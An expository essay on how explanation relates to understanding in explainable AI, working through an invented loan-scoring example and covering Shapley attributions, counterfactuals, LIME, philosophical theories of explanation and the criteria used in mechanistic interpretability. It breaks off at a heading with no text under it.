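# Explanation and understanding in explainable AI, and the ability approach to understanding

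## Explaining an AI output and understanding it

Explainable AI (XAI) is the branch of AI research that tries to make AI systems, or their outputs, understandable to people. Most current models learn their behaviour from data instead of following rules that a programmer wrote, and nobody can read the reason for an output directly from the numbers inside them. Longo, Brcic and colleagues (2023) write in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) 2.0* that the main goal of explanations is to make a model comprehensible to its stakeholders, including developers, users and the people whose cases the model decides.

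Explainable AI (XAI) aims at both explanation and understanding, which are easy to confuse. An explanation is something one can write down, such as a list of scores, a sentence about what would have changed the result, or a simpler rule. Understanding is a change in a person that lets them do something they couldn't do before. Philosophers disagree about which comes first. Some treat understanding as the grasp of a good explanation, while others define explanation by the understanding it produces. The logician Jeremy Avigad, writing about mathematics, analysed understanding as the possession of certain abilities. The disagreement matters in practice for XAI because a method can supply a correct explanation and still leave its reader unable to do what they needed to do.

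### Models, outputs and questions about them

A trained model can be pictured as a function from inputs to outputs. *From Explanations to Interpretability and Back* (Räz, 2024) describes supervised learning (learning from labelled examples) in terms of a function F that takes an input, such as a photograph, and returns an output, such as the label "cat". A training procedure adjusts the model's parameters until F fits a set of examples, and developers then check F against examples that were not used in training. The function is distinct from the machinery that computes it, since two models with quite different parameters can compute the same F.

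As a first approximation, Räz treats an explanation as an answer to a question of the form "Why is it the case that ...?". The explanandum is what the question asks about, and the explanans is what explains it. If a window shattered because someone threw a rock at it, the shattering is the explanandum and the rock's impact is the explanans. In XAI, the explanandum is usually an output, or else the workings of the model that produced it, as Páez (2020) notes in *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*.

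A small invented lender makes this concrete. All sums are in thousands, and the lender approves any application that scores at least 20.

- For debts up to 40, the score is income, minus half the debt, minus 10 for each late payment.
- For debts above 40, the score is income, minus the whole debt, minus 10 for each late payment.

An applicant with an income of 45, a debt of 30 and two late payments scores 45 − 15 − 20 = 10, and the lender refuses the loan. A refused loan is the standard case under American credit law, which, as Longo and colleagues point out, requires banks to give clear reasons for their decisions.

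The question "Why did the lender refuse?" is still imprecise. On Räz's analysis, the applicant may want to know why the answer was no rather than yes, which similar applications would have succeeded, or what function the lender uses. Once she knows the function, she may ask why the lender chose it over another, for instance why the whole debt counts above 40. Each question has a different answer, and the standard XAI methods differ mainly in which of these questions they answer.

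### The basic methods

Feature attribution gives each input feature a score for its contribution to one output. Many attribution methods use the Shapley value, a formula from game theory for dividing a joint gain among players. To compute it, one starts from a baseline, changes the features one at a time to the applicant's values, records how much the output changes each time, and averages each feature's changes over every possible order. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) shows that for a linear model, one common version reduces to the feature's weight times the difference between the applicant's value and the average value.

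Suppose the lender's past applicants all had debts of 40 or less, and averaged an income of 50, a debt of 20 and one late payment. Their mean score is 30. The refused applicant's attributions are then −5 for income, −5 for debt and −10 for late payments, which add up to the full drop from 30 to 10. Real models are harder to explain this way. Exact Shapley values require an average over all subsets of the features, and the number of subsets doubles with every added feature. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026), a survey, also lists misleading scores under certain model structures among the known limitations of Shapley values.

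A counterfactual explanation describes a change in the input that would have changed the output. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) introduced the idea to XAI in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*. In their example, a loan refused at an income of £30,000 would have been approved at £45,000. For the invented applicant, one fewer late payment gives 45 − 15 − 10 = 20 and approval. An income of 55 or a debt of 10 would have the same result. Which of the three changes is smallest depends on how distance between applications is measured, and Wachter and colleagues suggest dividing each change by the typical spread of that feature. A single counterfactual may depend on something the person cannot change, such as a late payment already on the record, so they recommend offering several.

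A surrogate model is a simpler model that approximates the original and stands in for it. The best-known surrogate method is LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?*. LIME generates variations on an input and runs the original model on each. It then fits a simple model, usually a linear one with few features, to the results, giving more weight to variations close to the original input. If LIME were applied to the refused applicant, using only variations with debts below 40, a linear fit to the scores would recover the lender's first rule exactly.

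Surrogates and attributions of this sort are local explanations, which concern one output, or one output and its close neighbours. A global explanation concerns the behaviour of the whole model. Räz points out that anyone who has the whole function can deduce every counterfactual from it, whereas no collection of facts about one neighbourhood yields the whole function. Ribeiro and colleagues warn of their own method that fidelity near one input does not imply fidelity elsewhere. Wachter and colleagues are harsher, writing that local approximations may be "arbitrarily bad for different inputs".

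### A correct explanation and a wrong prediction

If the refused applicant receives only the first rule, she has a correct explanation of her case. Her debt was 30, and the rule applies to debts up to 40. It uses the lender's own arithmetic, and the counterfactual about the late payment is true.

If we now ask her about someone with an income of 60, a debt of 50 and one late payment, she computes 60 − 25 − 10 = 25 and predicts approval, but the true score is 60 − 50 − 10 = 0. Nothing in her explanation was false, but she still lacks an ability that someone who understood the lender's model would have.

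One could reply that the applicant asked only about her own refusal, which she understands perfectly well, and not about the model. Páez does distinguish understanding a decision from understanding a model, though he treats them as levels of a single kind of understanding. The reply is fair, but people seldom want an explanation of a refusal for its own sake. Suppose the same applicant finds a better job and takes out a car loan, so that her income is 70 and her debt 45. The rule she learned gives a score of 27.5 and predicts approval, but the lender's score is 5. Her incomplete knowledge of the model therefore limits what she can do about her own case.

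Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) formalize this kind of gap in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*. They begin with the class of functions that the model might be computing. Learning the output for one input removes every function that gives a different output there. Learning the explanation also removes those that would have come with a different explanation. Günther and colleagues call the explanation informative if the remaining functions form a less complex class than before, where complexity is roughly how well the class can fit random noise. They prove that several popular kinds of explanation fail this test when the starting class is broad. Counterfactuals and gradients (the rates at which the output changes with each feature) are uninformative if the model could be any differentiable function, and Shapley-based attributions are uninformative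 if it could be any decision tree.

In the loan example, a reader who knows only that the applicant scored 10, and would have scored 20 with one fewer late payment, has no grounds for any belief about what the score would be with debts of 50.

How serious this problem is depends on the starting class. Günther and colleagues conclude that current local explanations are meaningless unless the developer vouches that the function is simple or that the explanation is stable. They also doubt that such explanations could satisfy Article 86 of the European Union's AI Act, one of the provisions that establish a right to explanation. Their conclusion seems too strong for cases where people rightly assume a good deal beforehand, such as that a higher income never lowers a credit score. Their positive results matter more here. A counterfactual becomes informative if the function cannot change too steeply,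 and an explanation can also be informative if it comes with a guarantee that it holds throughout a stated region.

The lender can easily fix the explanation by adding "for debts up to 40". The applicant will then decline to predict the outcome for a debt of 50 instead of predicting it wrongly. To predict it correctly, she also needs the second rule. For larger models, there may be no second rule short enough to give people. Wachter and colleagues trained a deliberately small neural network to predict law students' grades from three features, and even that had 941 weights. Printing them all would describe the function completely and accurately, but hardly any reader could use the description to predict a grade, so completeness does not guarantee this ability either.

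### What "objective" and "subjective" can mean

In the loan case, calling the explanation objective and the understanding subjective could express at least three different contrasts. Arguments about XAI go wrong when people switch from one of these contrasts to another.

One difference is that an explanation can state a fact that holds independently of any subject, whereas understanding is a state of a subject. For example, it may be a fact about a lender's decision function that an applicant with one fewer late payment would have been approved. This would be true even if no one read the explanation, but the ability to predict the lender's decisions must belong to someone.

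Some aspects of an explanation vary with the audience, while others are the same for everyone. Ribeiro and colleagues observe that machine-learning practitioners may be able to interpret a small Bayesian network, while laypeople may do better with a few weighted features. Räz accepts this variation but sets a limit to it. An explanation of which similar loan applications would have succeeded has to draw on where the lender's function switches from refusal to approval, and that is the same whoever asks.

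The remaining contrast is between evidence from testing a person's understanding and evidence from her own report of it. The applicant may say that everything is now clear to her, or an examiner may give her ten new applications and count her correct predictions. Her report and her score can differ, and Buschmeier, Buhl and colleagues (2023), in *Forms of Understanding for XAI-Explanations*, allow that an explanation may create only a false impression of understanding. The applicant who knows only the first rule runs this risk, since nothing she has learned suggests that there is a second.

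These contrasts do not coincide, so a state of a subject can also be a testable fact. Whether someone can read Greek varies from one person to the next, but we can test it by giving them a page of Greek. Understanding a model is likewise a testable fact about a person if it consists, even partly, in being able to do things. Accordingly, *GFGE* (Zhong, 2026), a framework for describing XAI methods, treats the recipient's understanding as an empirical question, which making information about the model visible does not answer. Räz worries that explanations become truly subjective once their success depends on what particular individuals can grasp, and he looks to the consensus of a scientific community for a firmer basis. His worry is about variation between audiences, and it gives no reason to think that whether a particular applicant has grasped a particular rule is a matter of opinion.

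Tests need care too. If all ten of the examiner's applications have debts below 40, the applicant gets full marks.

### Understanding a model and understanding the world through it

People also use models to learn about things other than the model. A biologist may train a model on patients' data to find out which genes affect the response to a drug, and have no interest in the model afterwards. Räz distinguishes understanding of a model from understanding with a model by the explanandum, the thing being explained. Understanding of a model concerns its function, parameters or training, while understanding with a model concerns the data or the part of the world the data came from.

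Chen and colleagues found that the two aims can call for different attributions from the same model. They compared two versions of the Shapley calculation that treat correlated features differently. The interventional version breaks the correlations, so a feature the model never uses scores zero. The observational version keeps them, so an unused feature can receive credit if it is correlated with a used one. In one experiment, they trained a model to predict defaults on real loans from an online lending site, ranked each applicant's features by attribution, and reset the top features one by one to their average values. The predicted risk of default fell much faster with the interventional ranking. They more or less acknowledge that the arithmetic nearly guarantees this result, since for a linear model the interventional score measures exactly how much resetting a feature to its average will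 change the prediction.

The other experiment used gene measurements from leukaemia patients and a drug response that the researchers simulated from 40 of 1,000 genes. The observational ranking recovered more of the 40. The model used a few genes from each correlated group, and the observational scores spread credit across the group, including to other genes among the 40. Chen and colleagues describe the interventional scores as true to the model and the observational ones as true to the data.

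The subject here is understanding the model. Understanding the lender's model includes knowing that the score of an applicant with one late payment and an income of 60 falls from 30 to 9 as the debt rises from 40 to 41. A person can understand the model completely even if the lender is badly wrong about how much riskier borrowers become at that point.

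## The view that explanation is objective

Philosophers who consider explanation more basic than understanding start from facts that hold whether or not anyone knows them, such as the fact that the refused applicant would have got her loan if she had made one fewer late payment. They hold that some facts account for others, that an explanation states this relation, and that understanding comes from grasping it. On this view, understanding is a by-product of explanation, and an explanation that nobody grasps is still an explanation.

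Scientific practice gives this view some support, because scientists speak of discovering why something happens, and people can only discover what is already true. Readers are also unreliable judges of explanations. A rejected applicant may find a false account of the decision clear and the true one baffling. If an account had to be clear to her to count as an explanation, and being clear were enough, the false account would explain the decision and the true one would not. The objective view avoids this result. It also lets us say what a confused reader is missing, because the explanation exists whether or not she understands it.

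### Hempel's deductive model

Hempel and Oppenheim (1948), in *Studies in the Logic of Explanation*, took explaining to mean answering the question "why?" and not only "what?". Their deductive-nomological model ("nomological" means "involving laws") treats the answer as an argument. The premises state particular facts and at least one general law, and the conclusion states what is to be explained (the explanandum). The premises must be true, and the conclusion must follow deductively from them but not from the premises without the law. For example, a magnet placed near a steel ball explains the ball's movement, given the law that magnets attract ferrous metals.

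Few real explanations look like this. Hempel replied in *Aspects of Scientific Explanation* (1965) that his account was meant as a standard for criticizing explanations, not as a description of how scientists talk. He compared it to a logician's definition of proof, which is also a standard for criticism and doesn't describe how mathematicians write. Someone who says that the butter melted because it was in a hot frying pan has left out a law, but the omission is harmless because anyone can supply it.

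Other gaps are more serious. Hempel's example is a slip of the pen that Freud made one September, when he wrote "Thursday, October 20th" under the correct date. Freud had few patients at the time and was expecting one on 20 October, so he attributed the slip to a wish that the day would come sooner. Even if it is a law that slips of the pen express strong wishes, it follows only that his slip would express the wish somehow, not that he would write that particular date. Many readers will find Freud's account satisfying, but by Hempel's standard it explains less than Freud claimed.

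Hempel kept understanding out of his model for a related reason. The philosopher Michael Scriven had argued that a complete explanation connects its subject to things the questioner already understands. Hempel answered that words such as "comprehensible" have no place in logic, because they refer to the psychological or pragmatic side of explanation. In the pragmatic sense, whether something counts as an explanation varies from person to person. Hempel wanted a sense of explanation that does not depend on who is asking.

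### An objective kind of understanding

Friedman (1974), in *Explanation and Scientific Understanding*, agreed that philosophers should look for a notion of explanation that does not vary from person to person. He objected that Hempel had conflated two meanings of "pragmatic", psychological and subjective. Understanding is psychological because it concerns people's thoughts and beliefs, but it need not be subjective. Rational belief is psychological too, yet if certain evidence makes a belief rational, it does so for anyone who has that evidence. Friedman saw no reason why scientific understanding could not be objective in the same way, and constant across a fairly large class of people.

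Friedman therefore asked more of a theory of explanation than Hempel had. The theory must identify the relation that makes one phenomenon explain another, and it must also explain why that relation gives people understanding. Hempel offered an answer of sorts, that a deductive explanation shows the event was to be expected. Friedman thought this plainly insufficient. A falling barometer gives us good grounds to expect a storm but doesn't help us understand why storms occur. Hempel's answer is also hard to apply to general laws, which don't happen at a particular time and so can't be expected in advance.

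The lender's letters could work like the barometer. If the lender prints all refusals, and nothing else, on grey paper, the applicant can deduce from the colour of her letter that her application failed, but she still won't know why.

Friedman also insisted that familiarity is not understanding. Most people know how their refrigerator behaves without knowing why. We also do not have to understand what we use to explain something. Physicists, for example, explain a great deal by the behaviour of fundamental particles, which they may have to accept as brute fact.

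Friedman's position does not fit the by-product view neatly. He thought that we learn what explanation is by learning what understanding is, and vice versa, and that we could not define understanding in advance and then test theories of explanation against the definition. Even so, he rejected accounts of explanation because they implied the wrong sort of understanding, so on his view what counts as an explanation depends partly on understanding.

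### Causes, and what it takes to grasp them

Wesley Salmon answered the barometer problem with his ontic conception of explanation ("ontic" means "concerning what exists"), on which explaining an event means showing how it fits into the causal structure of the world. The barometer does not explain the storm, even if we can deduce the storm from its reading, because it does not cause the storm. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theories of Explanation* contrasts this with Hempel's theory, which deals only in logical form and mentions no physical connection between what is being explained and the facts that explain it.

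*What is Interpretability?* (Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher, 2020) describes the two elements of Salmon's account, causal processes and causal interactions. A causal process, such as a sound wave crossing a room, carries its own structure continuously through space and time. A causal interaction occurs when processes meet and change one another. Noise-cancelling headphones, for example, make an incoming sound wave interact with an inverted copy of itself.

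Carl Craver, a philosopher of neuroscience, describes a more radical version, in which explanations are the causes and mechanisms themselves rather than descriptions of them. Explanations in this sense cannot be right or wrong, because they just exist. Erasmus and colleagues do not adopt this version, although it would suit their argument. On this version, every neural network has an explanation merely because the network exists, which is not what people who call for explainable AI are asking for.

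Michael Strevens and Kareem Khalifa, as Erasmus and colleagues report them, both define understanding in terms of explanation. On both accounts, an explanation must exist before anyone can understand the phenomenon. For Strevens, to understand a phenomenon is to grasp a correct scientific explanation of it, and grasping is a psychological state. Khalifa says that people understand a phenomenon to the extent that they grasp its "explanatory nexus". He likens this grasp to scientific knowledge, which comes close to reducing understanding to knowing the explanation.

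Erasmus and colleagues take this to count against philosophers who say that an explanation must produce understanding. They argue that if understanding requires both an explanation and something from the person, then a person can have the explanation without the understanding. This does not quite follow, because a philosopher who thinks that explanations are always explanations for someone can agree that understanding requires explanation and add that explanation also requires understanding. When Sally understands an account and John does not, this philosopher will say that it explains the matter to Sally but not to John. The example does not settle the dispute, although defenders of the objective view have the advantage that they can say what John has failed to grasp.

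### A mammogram classifier explained four ways

Many researchers assume that AI faces a trade-off between accuracy and explainability, because more accurate networks are more complex. Erasmus and colleagues reply that complexity threatens only our understanding of a network, not its explainability. Their example is a classifier from researchers at MIT and Massachusetts General Hospital, which grades the density of breast tissue in mammograms. Dense tissue is a risk factor for breast cancer. The classifier is an 18-layer neural network trained on 41,479 mammograms. In testing, it agreed with expert assessments 77% of the time across four grades of density, and 87% of the time when the only categories were dense and non-dense. In clinical use, agreement was 90% and 94%, respectively.

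Hempel's deductive model gives an explanation of any single reading. The premises list the numbers that encode the image, the network's architecture, all its weights, and the rule that the network outputs the most probable grade. The grade follows by arithmetic. To explain the classifier's accuracy, Erasmus and colleagues use Hempel's statistical model, in which the premises only make the conclusion probable. Here the premises describe the training procedure and the training images, and the conclusion is that the classifier's readings are probably correct.

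On Salmon's causal account, the image's passage through the layers is a set of causal processes, and the signals between nodes are causal interactions. The new mechanists, a more recent school, explain a phenomenon by the entities and activities that regularly produce it. Here the entities are nodes and layers, and their activity is signalling, which begins with an image and ends with a grade. The explanation could extend down to the computer's circuits, but Erasmus and colleagues stop at the nodes unless there is some sign that the hardware affects the result. They allow that there may also be higher-level mechanisms, which are the subject of mechanistic interpretability.

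None of these models limits the size of an explanation. If a conclusion follows from one law, it also follows from ten more detailed laws that together entail the first, and a mechanism with a million parts is still a mechanism. Erasmus and colleagues call this the indefeasibility of explanation, meaning that added complexity may make an explanation worse or harder to follow but does not make the phenomenon any less explainable.

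Räz finds the deductive part of the argument unconvincing. Philosophers already know of poor explanations with a good deductive form, so showing that an account of a network has this form achieves little. The grey letter illustrates his point. In defence of Erasmus and colleagues, the weights of a network differ from the colour of the paper because the network computes its output from them.

Another fault of a complete list of weights is that it can include some that had no effect on a given reading. Some nodes send a signal only when their input passes a threshold. If a node sends no signal for a given mammogram, the weights on its outgoing connections contribute nothing to the reading, but they still appear in the list. Erasmus and colleagues accept that irrelevant premises make an explanation worse without destroying it, but they deny that the complexity of accurate networks is irrelevant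 in this way. They seem right about a network's behaviour as a whole but wrong about many single readings. This fault is also objective, because the list would mix relevant and irrelevant facts even for a reader with unlimited patience.

### Interpretation as a separate operation

A radiologist cannot use a list of weights. The remedy, according to Erasmus and colleagues, is interpretation, which they define as using one explanation to produce another that is more understandable. In their terms, most of what XAI researchers call explanation methods are methods of interpretation.

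One such method narrows the explanandum. Suppose a network has learned to return the absolute value of a number, so that both −3 and 3 give 3. Someone who cares only about positive inputs can replace this function with a simpler one, which returns the input unchanged. The lender's rule for debts up to 40 is a local interpretation of the same kind. Another method replaces the network with an approximation, as LIME does within a small neighbourhood. A third method keeps the behaviour exactly the same and changes only the form, in the hope that the new form will be more familiar. This can help because a person may understand one form but not an equivalent one, just as they may understand a sentence in English but not its exact translation into Finnish.

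Erasmus and colleagues have a practical reason for separating interpretation from explanation. If only simple explanations counted, the demand for explainable AI would become a demand for simple and possibly weaker models. On their account, a hospital can keep its complex classifier and produce different interpretations of it for different users. The separation also preserves the original explanation, so the simplified one can be checked against it by measuring how far the approximation's outputs differ from the network's.

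A decision tree, which is a branching series of questions, can in principle approximate a neural network as closely as one likes, but trees that match useful networks tend to be very large. Shrinking the tree makes it less accurate.

The account also does not specify what makes one explanation more understandable than another, which is where XAI most needs help. It defines interpretation by its aim of producing a more understandable explanation. Erasmus and colleagues admit this gap, writing that nobody can judge whether an interpretation has succeeded without first deciding which features of explanations provide understanding.

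### Explanation as answers to "what if?"

Stefan Buijsman, a philosopher at Delft University of Technology, includes more in his account of explanation itself. In *Machine Learning Models as Mathematics*, Buijsman (2026) recalls that he applied the philosopher James Woodward's interventionist framework to AI in 2022. Roughly, in this framework, one variable causes another if an intervention on the first would change the second. An intervention is a change from outside that affects the second variable only through the first.

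On this account, explaining an output means giving a generalization that returns the actual output for the actual input and correctly returns a different output for at least one other input. The lender's rule for debts up to 40 qualifies because it gives both the refused applicant's score and the higher score she would have had with one fewer late payment.

On this view, a bare counterfactual is not an explanation. For example, a thrown ball probably would not have broken a window if the Earth had been vastly more massive, because it would have dropped before reaching the window. But saying so explains nothing to someone who does not know how the Earth's mass affects falling. When counterfactual explanations in XAI work, it is because the reader infers a rule from them, and the reader may infer the wrong one. Attributions also fall short, because they identify the features that matter without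 showing how the output depends on them.

Interventionists also count one explanation as deeper than another if people can use it to answer more questions, more accurately, about what would have happened if things had been different. Defenders of the objective view therefore have a good reply to the case of the applicant who had a correct explanation but made a wrong prediction. Her explanation was shallow because she couldn't use it to answer any questions about debts above 40. The two rules together form a deeper explanation, and its depth depends on how the rules relate to the lender's function, not on who reads them.

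Depth does not fully account for why some explanations are better than others, though. An enormous table could list the lender's score for every possible application. It could be used to answer every question that the two rules can, just as accurately. Interventionists can often prefer one explanation to another because its variables are more abstract. If a pigeon has learned to peck at anything red, "it saw red" explains a peck better than "it saw scarlet". But the table and the rules use the same variables and describe the same function, so abstraction gives no reason to prefer the rules. Anyone who prefers them seems to do so because a person can grasp them.

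### Machine-learning systems as mathematical objects

In his 2026 chapter, Buijsman argues that causal language does not strictly fit machine-learning systems. Computer scientists present such a system as a function that a procedure fits to examples, and people who ask about its outputs want to know about this function, not about the electrical charges in a chip. Moreover, a program can run on many machines, any of which may run it wrongly, so the program cannot be identical with what one machine does. Buijsman concludes that a machine-learning system is an abstract object, and plausibly a mathematical one. Abstract objects do not cause anything, so when Erasmus and colleagues describe causal processes in the mammogram classifier, they are describing a computer that runs it.

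That leaves counterfactual dependence. The output depends on the input, because a different input could have given a different output. In the same sense, the function depends on the training data. For example, developers of facial recognition systems traced poor accuracy on darker-skinned faces to training data with mostly lighter-skinned faces, and greatly reduced the accuracy gap by making the data more representative.

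Counterfactuals are hard to evaluate in mathematics, however, because mathematical truths could not have been otherwise. A common way to judge "if A had been true, B would have been true" is to consider the possible worlds most like ours in which A is true, but there is no possible world in which 2 + 2 equals 5. Buijsman borrows a solution from Sam Baron, Mark Colyvan and David Ripley, who also consider impossible worlds. On their rule, the counterfactual is true if some world where A and B both hold is closer to ours than any world where A holds and B does not.

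Most questions in XAI can be answered with less machinery than this. Ordinary arithmetic gives the refused applicant's score with one late payment instead of two, and such an applicant is possible. Buijsman himself evaluates such counterfactuals by asking what the actual system would return for the other input.

Impossible worlds are more useful for what Marc Lange calls explanations by constraint. Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan proved that, apart from special cases, no system can satisfy three common definitions of fairness between groups at the same time. Buijsman uses their theorem to explain why developers keep facing a trade-off between these definitions. Asking what would have happened without the constraint means supposing that the theorem is false, and it really is impossible for a theorem to be false.

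A second difficulty is that explanation runs in one direction, while equations work in both. We can calculate a flagpole's height from the length of its shadow and the angle of the sun, or the length from the height and the angle. But the height explains the length, not the other way round, because the height causes the length. Similarly, we can deduce from the applicant's score of 10, her income of 45 and her debt of 30 that she made two late payments, but her score does not explain why she paid late.

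Baron and colleagues answer that a change of input determines the output, but several different inputs could produce the same change in output. A score of 20, for instance, could have come from one fewer late payment, a higher income or a smaller debt. Lange objects that only one input remains possible once we describe the situation in enough detail. Buijsman agrees and cites XAI's counterfactual methods as support. Once someone has chosen a way to measure the distance between inputs, such a method can return the single nearest input that would give the desired output.

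His own solution is to look at the order in which a program runs. The data must exist before training begins, and the input must exist before the system can compute an output. In any run, the computer determines later values from earlier ones. If an engineer overwrote the output by hand, the input would stay the same.

This gives the right direction for ordinary outputs, even for a program that calculates a flagpole's height from its shadow. Outside the program the height explains the shadow, but in the program the length of the shadow explains the output. However, Buijsman gets this direction by relying on the asymmetry of causation in actual runs, so it depends on the causes he removed from the explanation. The solution also does not extend to explanations by constraint, since a theorem about fairness does not run. Buijsman accepts this and concludes that the asymmetry has different sources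 in different cases.

His rejection of causal accounts also goes too far. Suppose a memory fault makes a hospital's computer display "dense" for an image that the classifier's function maps to "fatty". A causal account can explain why "dense" appeared on the screen, but the function cannot. When the computer works properly, both kinds of explanation are available, one for an event on the screen and the other for the value of the function. Neither refers to a reader, so this dispute does not threaten the view that explanation is objective.

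### How much may depend on the audience

Räz wants to keep explanations objective without cutting them off from people entirely. In his view, an explanation needs a basis in fact, and people must also be able to grasp it, at least in principle, after suitable training or with guidance. The two requirements pull against each other. One could cite the whole history of an output, including the model, its training and all the data, but Räz denies that this would be an explanation, because it is too large for anyone to grasp. To make it graspable, someone has to leave things out or deliberately simplify them. Objectivity is therefore under threat from two sides, from dependence on the subject and from the loss of truth that simplification brings. (Philosophers also dispute whether an explanation has to be true at all.)

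He allows a moderate dependence on context. "Why did Adam eat the apple?" may mean why Adam ate it rather than somebody else, or why he ate the apple rather than the pie. The situation determines which question is meant, and the facts then determine the answer. The audience may also affect how much detail to give. Räz suggests that a layperson could receive a sketch of the expert's explanation, along with an expert's guidance on where the sketch departs from the full explanation. This would take far more work than producing one sketch for everybody.

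Räz rejects radical dependence, in which the context also decides what can count as an answer. If satisfying the applicant were enough, her horoscope could explain why the lender refused her, provided she believed in horoscopes. Philip Kitcher and Salmon raised the same problem for Bas van Fraassen's pragmatic theory of explanation.

The objective view is compatible with letting context determine the question, since even Hempel insisted on being clear about exactly what is to be explained. Requiring that people be able to grasp the answer is a larger concession, because whether there is an explanation then depends partly on human psychology. Räz limits this dependence by appealing to what a scientific community can grasp rather than what one person can.

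Räz would therefore disagree with Erasmus and colleagues about the mammogram classifier. No radiologist, however well trained, could take in every weight and every step of the arithmetic. For Räz, then, the complete list explains nothing, while for Erasmus and colleagues it fully explains the classifier's reading. They could agree on every fact about the network and the radiologist and still disagree about whether a hospital that had promised its patients an explanation could keep that promise by printing out the weights.

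## Judging explanations of neural networks without a reader

The lender's two rules and the enormous table of scores describe the same function, and so far the only reason to prefer the rules has been that people can grasp them. Another reason may be that the rules allow shorter proofs, since the length of a proof doesn't depend on who reads it. Suppose someone wants to prove that the lender never approves an applicant with an income below 20. With the rules, the proof takes one line: the score is income minus amounts that are never negative, so it cannot reach 20. With the table, somebody has to check every row with an income below 20.

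Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who explain neural networks by identifying the internal parts and computations behind their behaviour, have turned this idea into a way to score explanations without human subjects. Their older test, in which they change part of the network and compare the result with what the explanation predicts, doesn't need human subjects either.

### What a mechanistic explanation claims

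A mechanistic explanation is a claim about which parts of a network matter for some behaviour, what each part does, and how the parts work together. Often no engineer designed those parts. Kästner and Crook, in *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability*, describe a group of neurons in the image classifier InceptionV1 that detects curves. Chris Olah and colleagues found it by generating the image that most strongly activates each neuron, sorting the neurons into families, and tracing connections back from the curve detectors to the input. The group spans five layers and about 50,000 parameters, but how it works can be described in a few sentences. Early neurons respond to small oriented patterns, later neurons combine these patterns into lines, and even later ones combine the lines into curves.

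A rival explanation was that the neurons responded to particular curved objects. Olah's team tested this with artificial curves and found that changing the colour or fill made no difference to the neurons' responses. One member then built a curve detector by hand, using the explanation that the neurons detected curves, which had to be precise enough to set the weights. The detector responded to images much as the original did.

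The philosophers Kästner and Crook think that safety requires explanations of this kind. They call the usual approach in XAI "divide-and-conquer", because researchers pick a method to suit each audience and question. They accept that LIME and counterfactuals do these limited jobs well. But they object that no collection of such answers shows how the system works as a whole, which people need to know to anticipate its behaviour on untried inputs. The applicant who knew only the lender's first rule had the same problem.

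CLIP, a model trained to match images with text, classifies an apple as a phone if someone sticks a label reading "phone" on it. An attribution method could highlight the label without explaining why CLIP relies on it. Researchers who studied the inside of the model found neurons that respond to both images and text, which made the mistake easy to explain and predict. A similar weakness would be dangerous in an airport weapons scanner.

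The argument against relying on local explanations is convincing, but the curve detector is only a small part of one network, so explaining it doesn't yet provide the understanding of a whole system that Kästner and Crook want. In response to worries about scale, they argue that researchers need not examine every parameter, because patterns recur within a network and fairly abstract descriptions are often enough. They also admit that the work takes a lot of resources and may be worthwhile only where the stakes are high.

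### Changing the parts

Suppose a network has learned to reproduce the lender's scores, and a researcher claims that a group of its neurons holds the deduction for debt. For the refused applicant, whose debt is 30, the deduction is 15. The researcher runs the network on another application with a debt of 10, copies the activity of those neurons into the refused applicant's run, and changes nothing else. If the claim is right, the deduction becomes 5 and the refused applicant's score rises from 10 to 20. If the score stays at 10, the claim is wrong, even if the neurons' activity closely follows the debt.

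*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) adopts three conditions from Jacqueline Harding for saying that neurons represent a property. First, the neurons' activity must carry information about the property. Second, the network must use that information, so that removing it worsens performance. Third, someone must be able to make the network misrepresent the property, as the researcher does by copying in the wrong debt. Researchers can check only the first condition by observation alone.

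Researchers can test a whole explanation in the same way. In a method called causal abstraction, they match groups of neurons to the variables of a simpler causal model. They then require changes to the neurons to have the same effects as the corresponding changes to the variables. Ayonrinde and Jaburi's *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), the second paper in the series, also describes three criteria for a circuit, meaning the part of a network that supposedly produces a behaviour:

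- A circuit is faithful if it behaves like the full network.
- It is complete if the two still behave alike after researchers remove the same components from both. A circuit that left out a backup component could pass the first test and fail this one.
- It is minimal if every component makes a large difference under at least some such removals.

These criteria conflict, because adding components tends to improve completeness but reduce minimality. Finding the best circuit is also computationally hard, so search programs usually return approximations.

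### Four conditions for a valid explanation

Ayonrinde and Jaburi require an explanation to match more than a network's behaviour. They think a network that has learned to generalize already contains an explanation of its behaviour in its learned structure, and that researchers try to extract this explanation. They define an explanation as faithful to the extent that the intermediate values it gives for each layer match the network's actual values over some set of inputs. For example, two programs could both compute the lender's score, one by subtracting the debt first and the other by subtracting the late payments first. They would always give the same score, but an explanation that matched the steps of one would not match the steps of the other.

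A valid mechanistic explanation, on their account, meets four conditions. It is model-level, so it concerns the network itself, not the surrounding software that picks words from a language model's probabilities or connects it to tools. This limits how useful the explanation is, since people mostly deal with whole systems. It is also ontic, roughly in Salmon's sense, meaning it refers to things that really exist in the model. Saying that the aether pushed a bottle and the bottle pushed a pen off the desk describes a causal chain, but it fails this condition because the aether doesn't exist.

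Third, the explanation must be causal-mechanistic, meaning that it gives an unbroken chain of steps from cause to effect. The law that all metals expand when heated can be cited to explain why a hot rod grew longer, but it gives no mechanism. The mechanism is that the heated atoms vibrate more vigorously and move further apart. Finally, the explanation must be falsifiable, meaning that it yields predictions a test could contradict.

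None of the four conditions refers to a reader, which may be why they are too permissive. A record of every step a network takes on one input seems to satisfy all of them, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that such a record is a formal proof that the network gives its output on that input. They don't consider it a good explanation, because it is neither concise nor illuminating. In their view, the best explanation depends on the concepts readers already have and on what readers want to do with it. Compression alone isn't enough, since a zip file is shorter than the original document but no easier to understand.

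The conditions also don't settle disputes between rival explanations. *Evaluating Explanations* reports that two teams studying the same task produced apparently valid explanations of the same model that proposed incompatible mechanisms. Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue elsewhere that it would be a miracle if an explanation predicted the activity in every layer, and survived interventions, without being roughly true. If so, at least one of the two explanations must have been less successful than it looked, and researchers need a stricter test to find out which.

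### Finding the largest of four numbers

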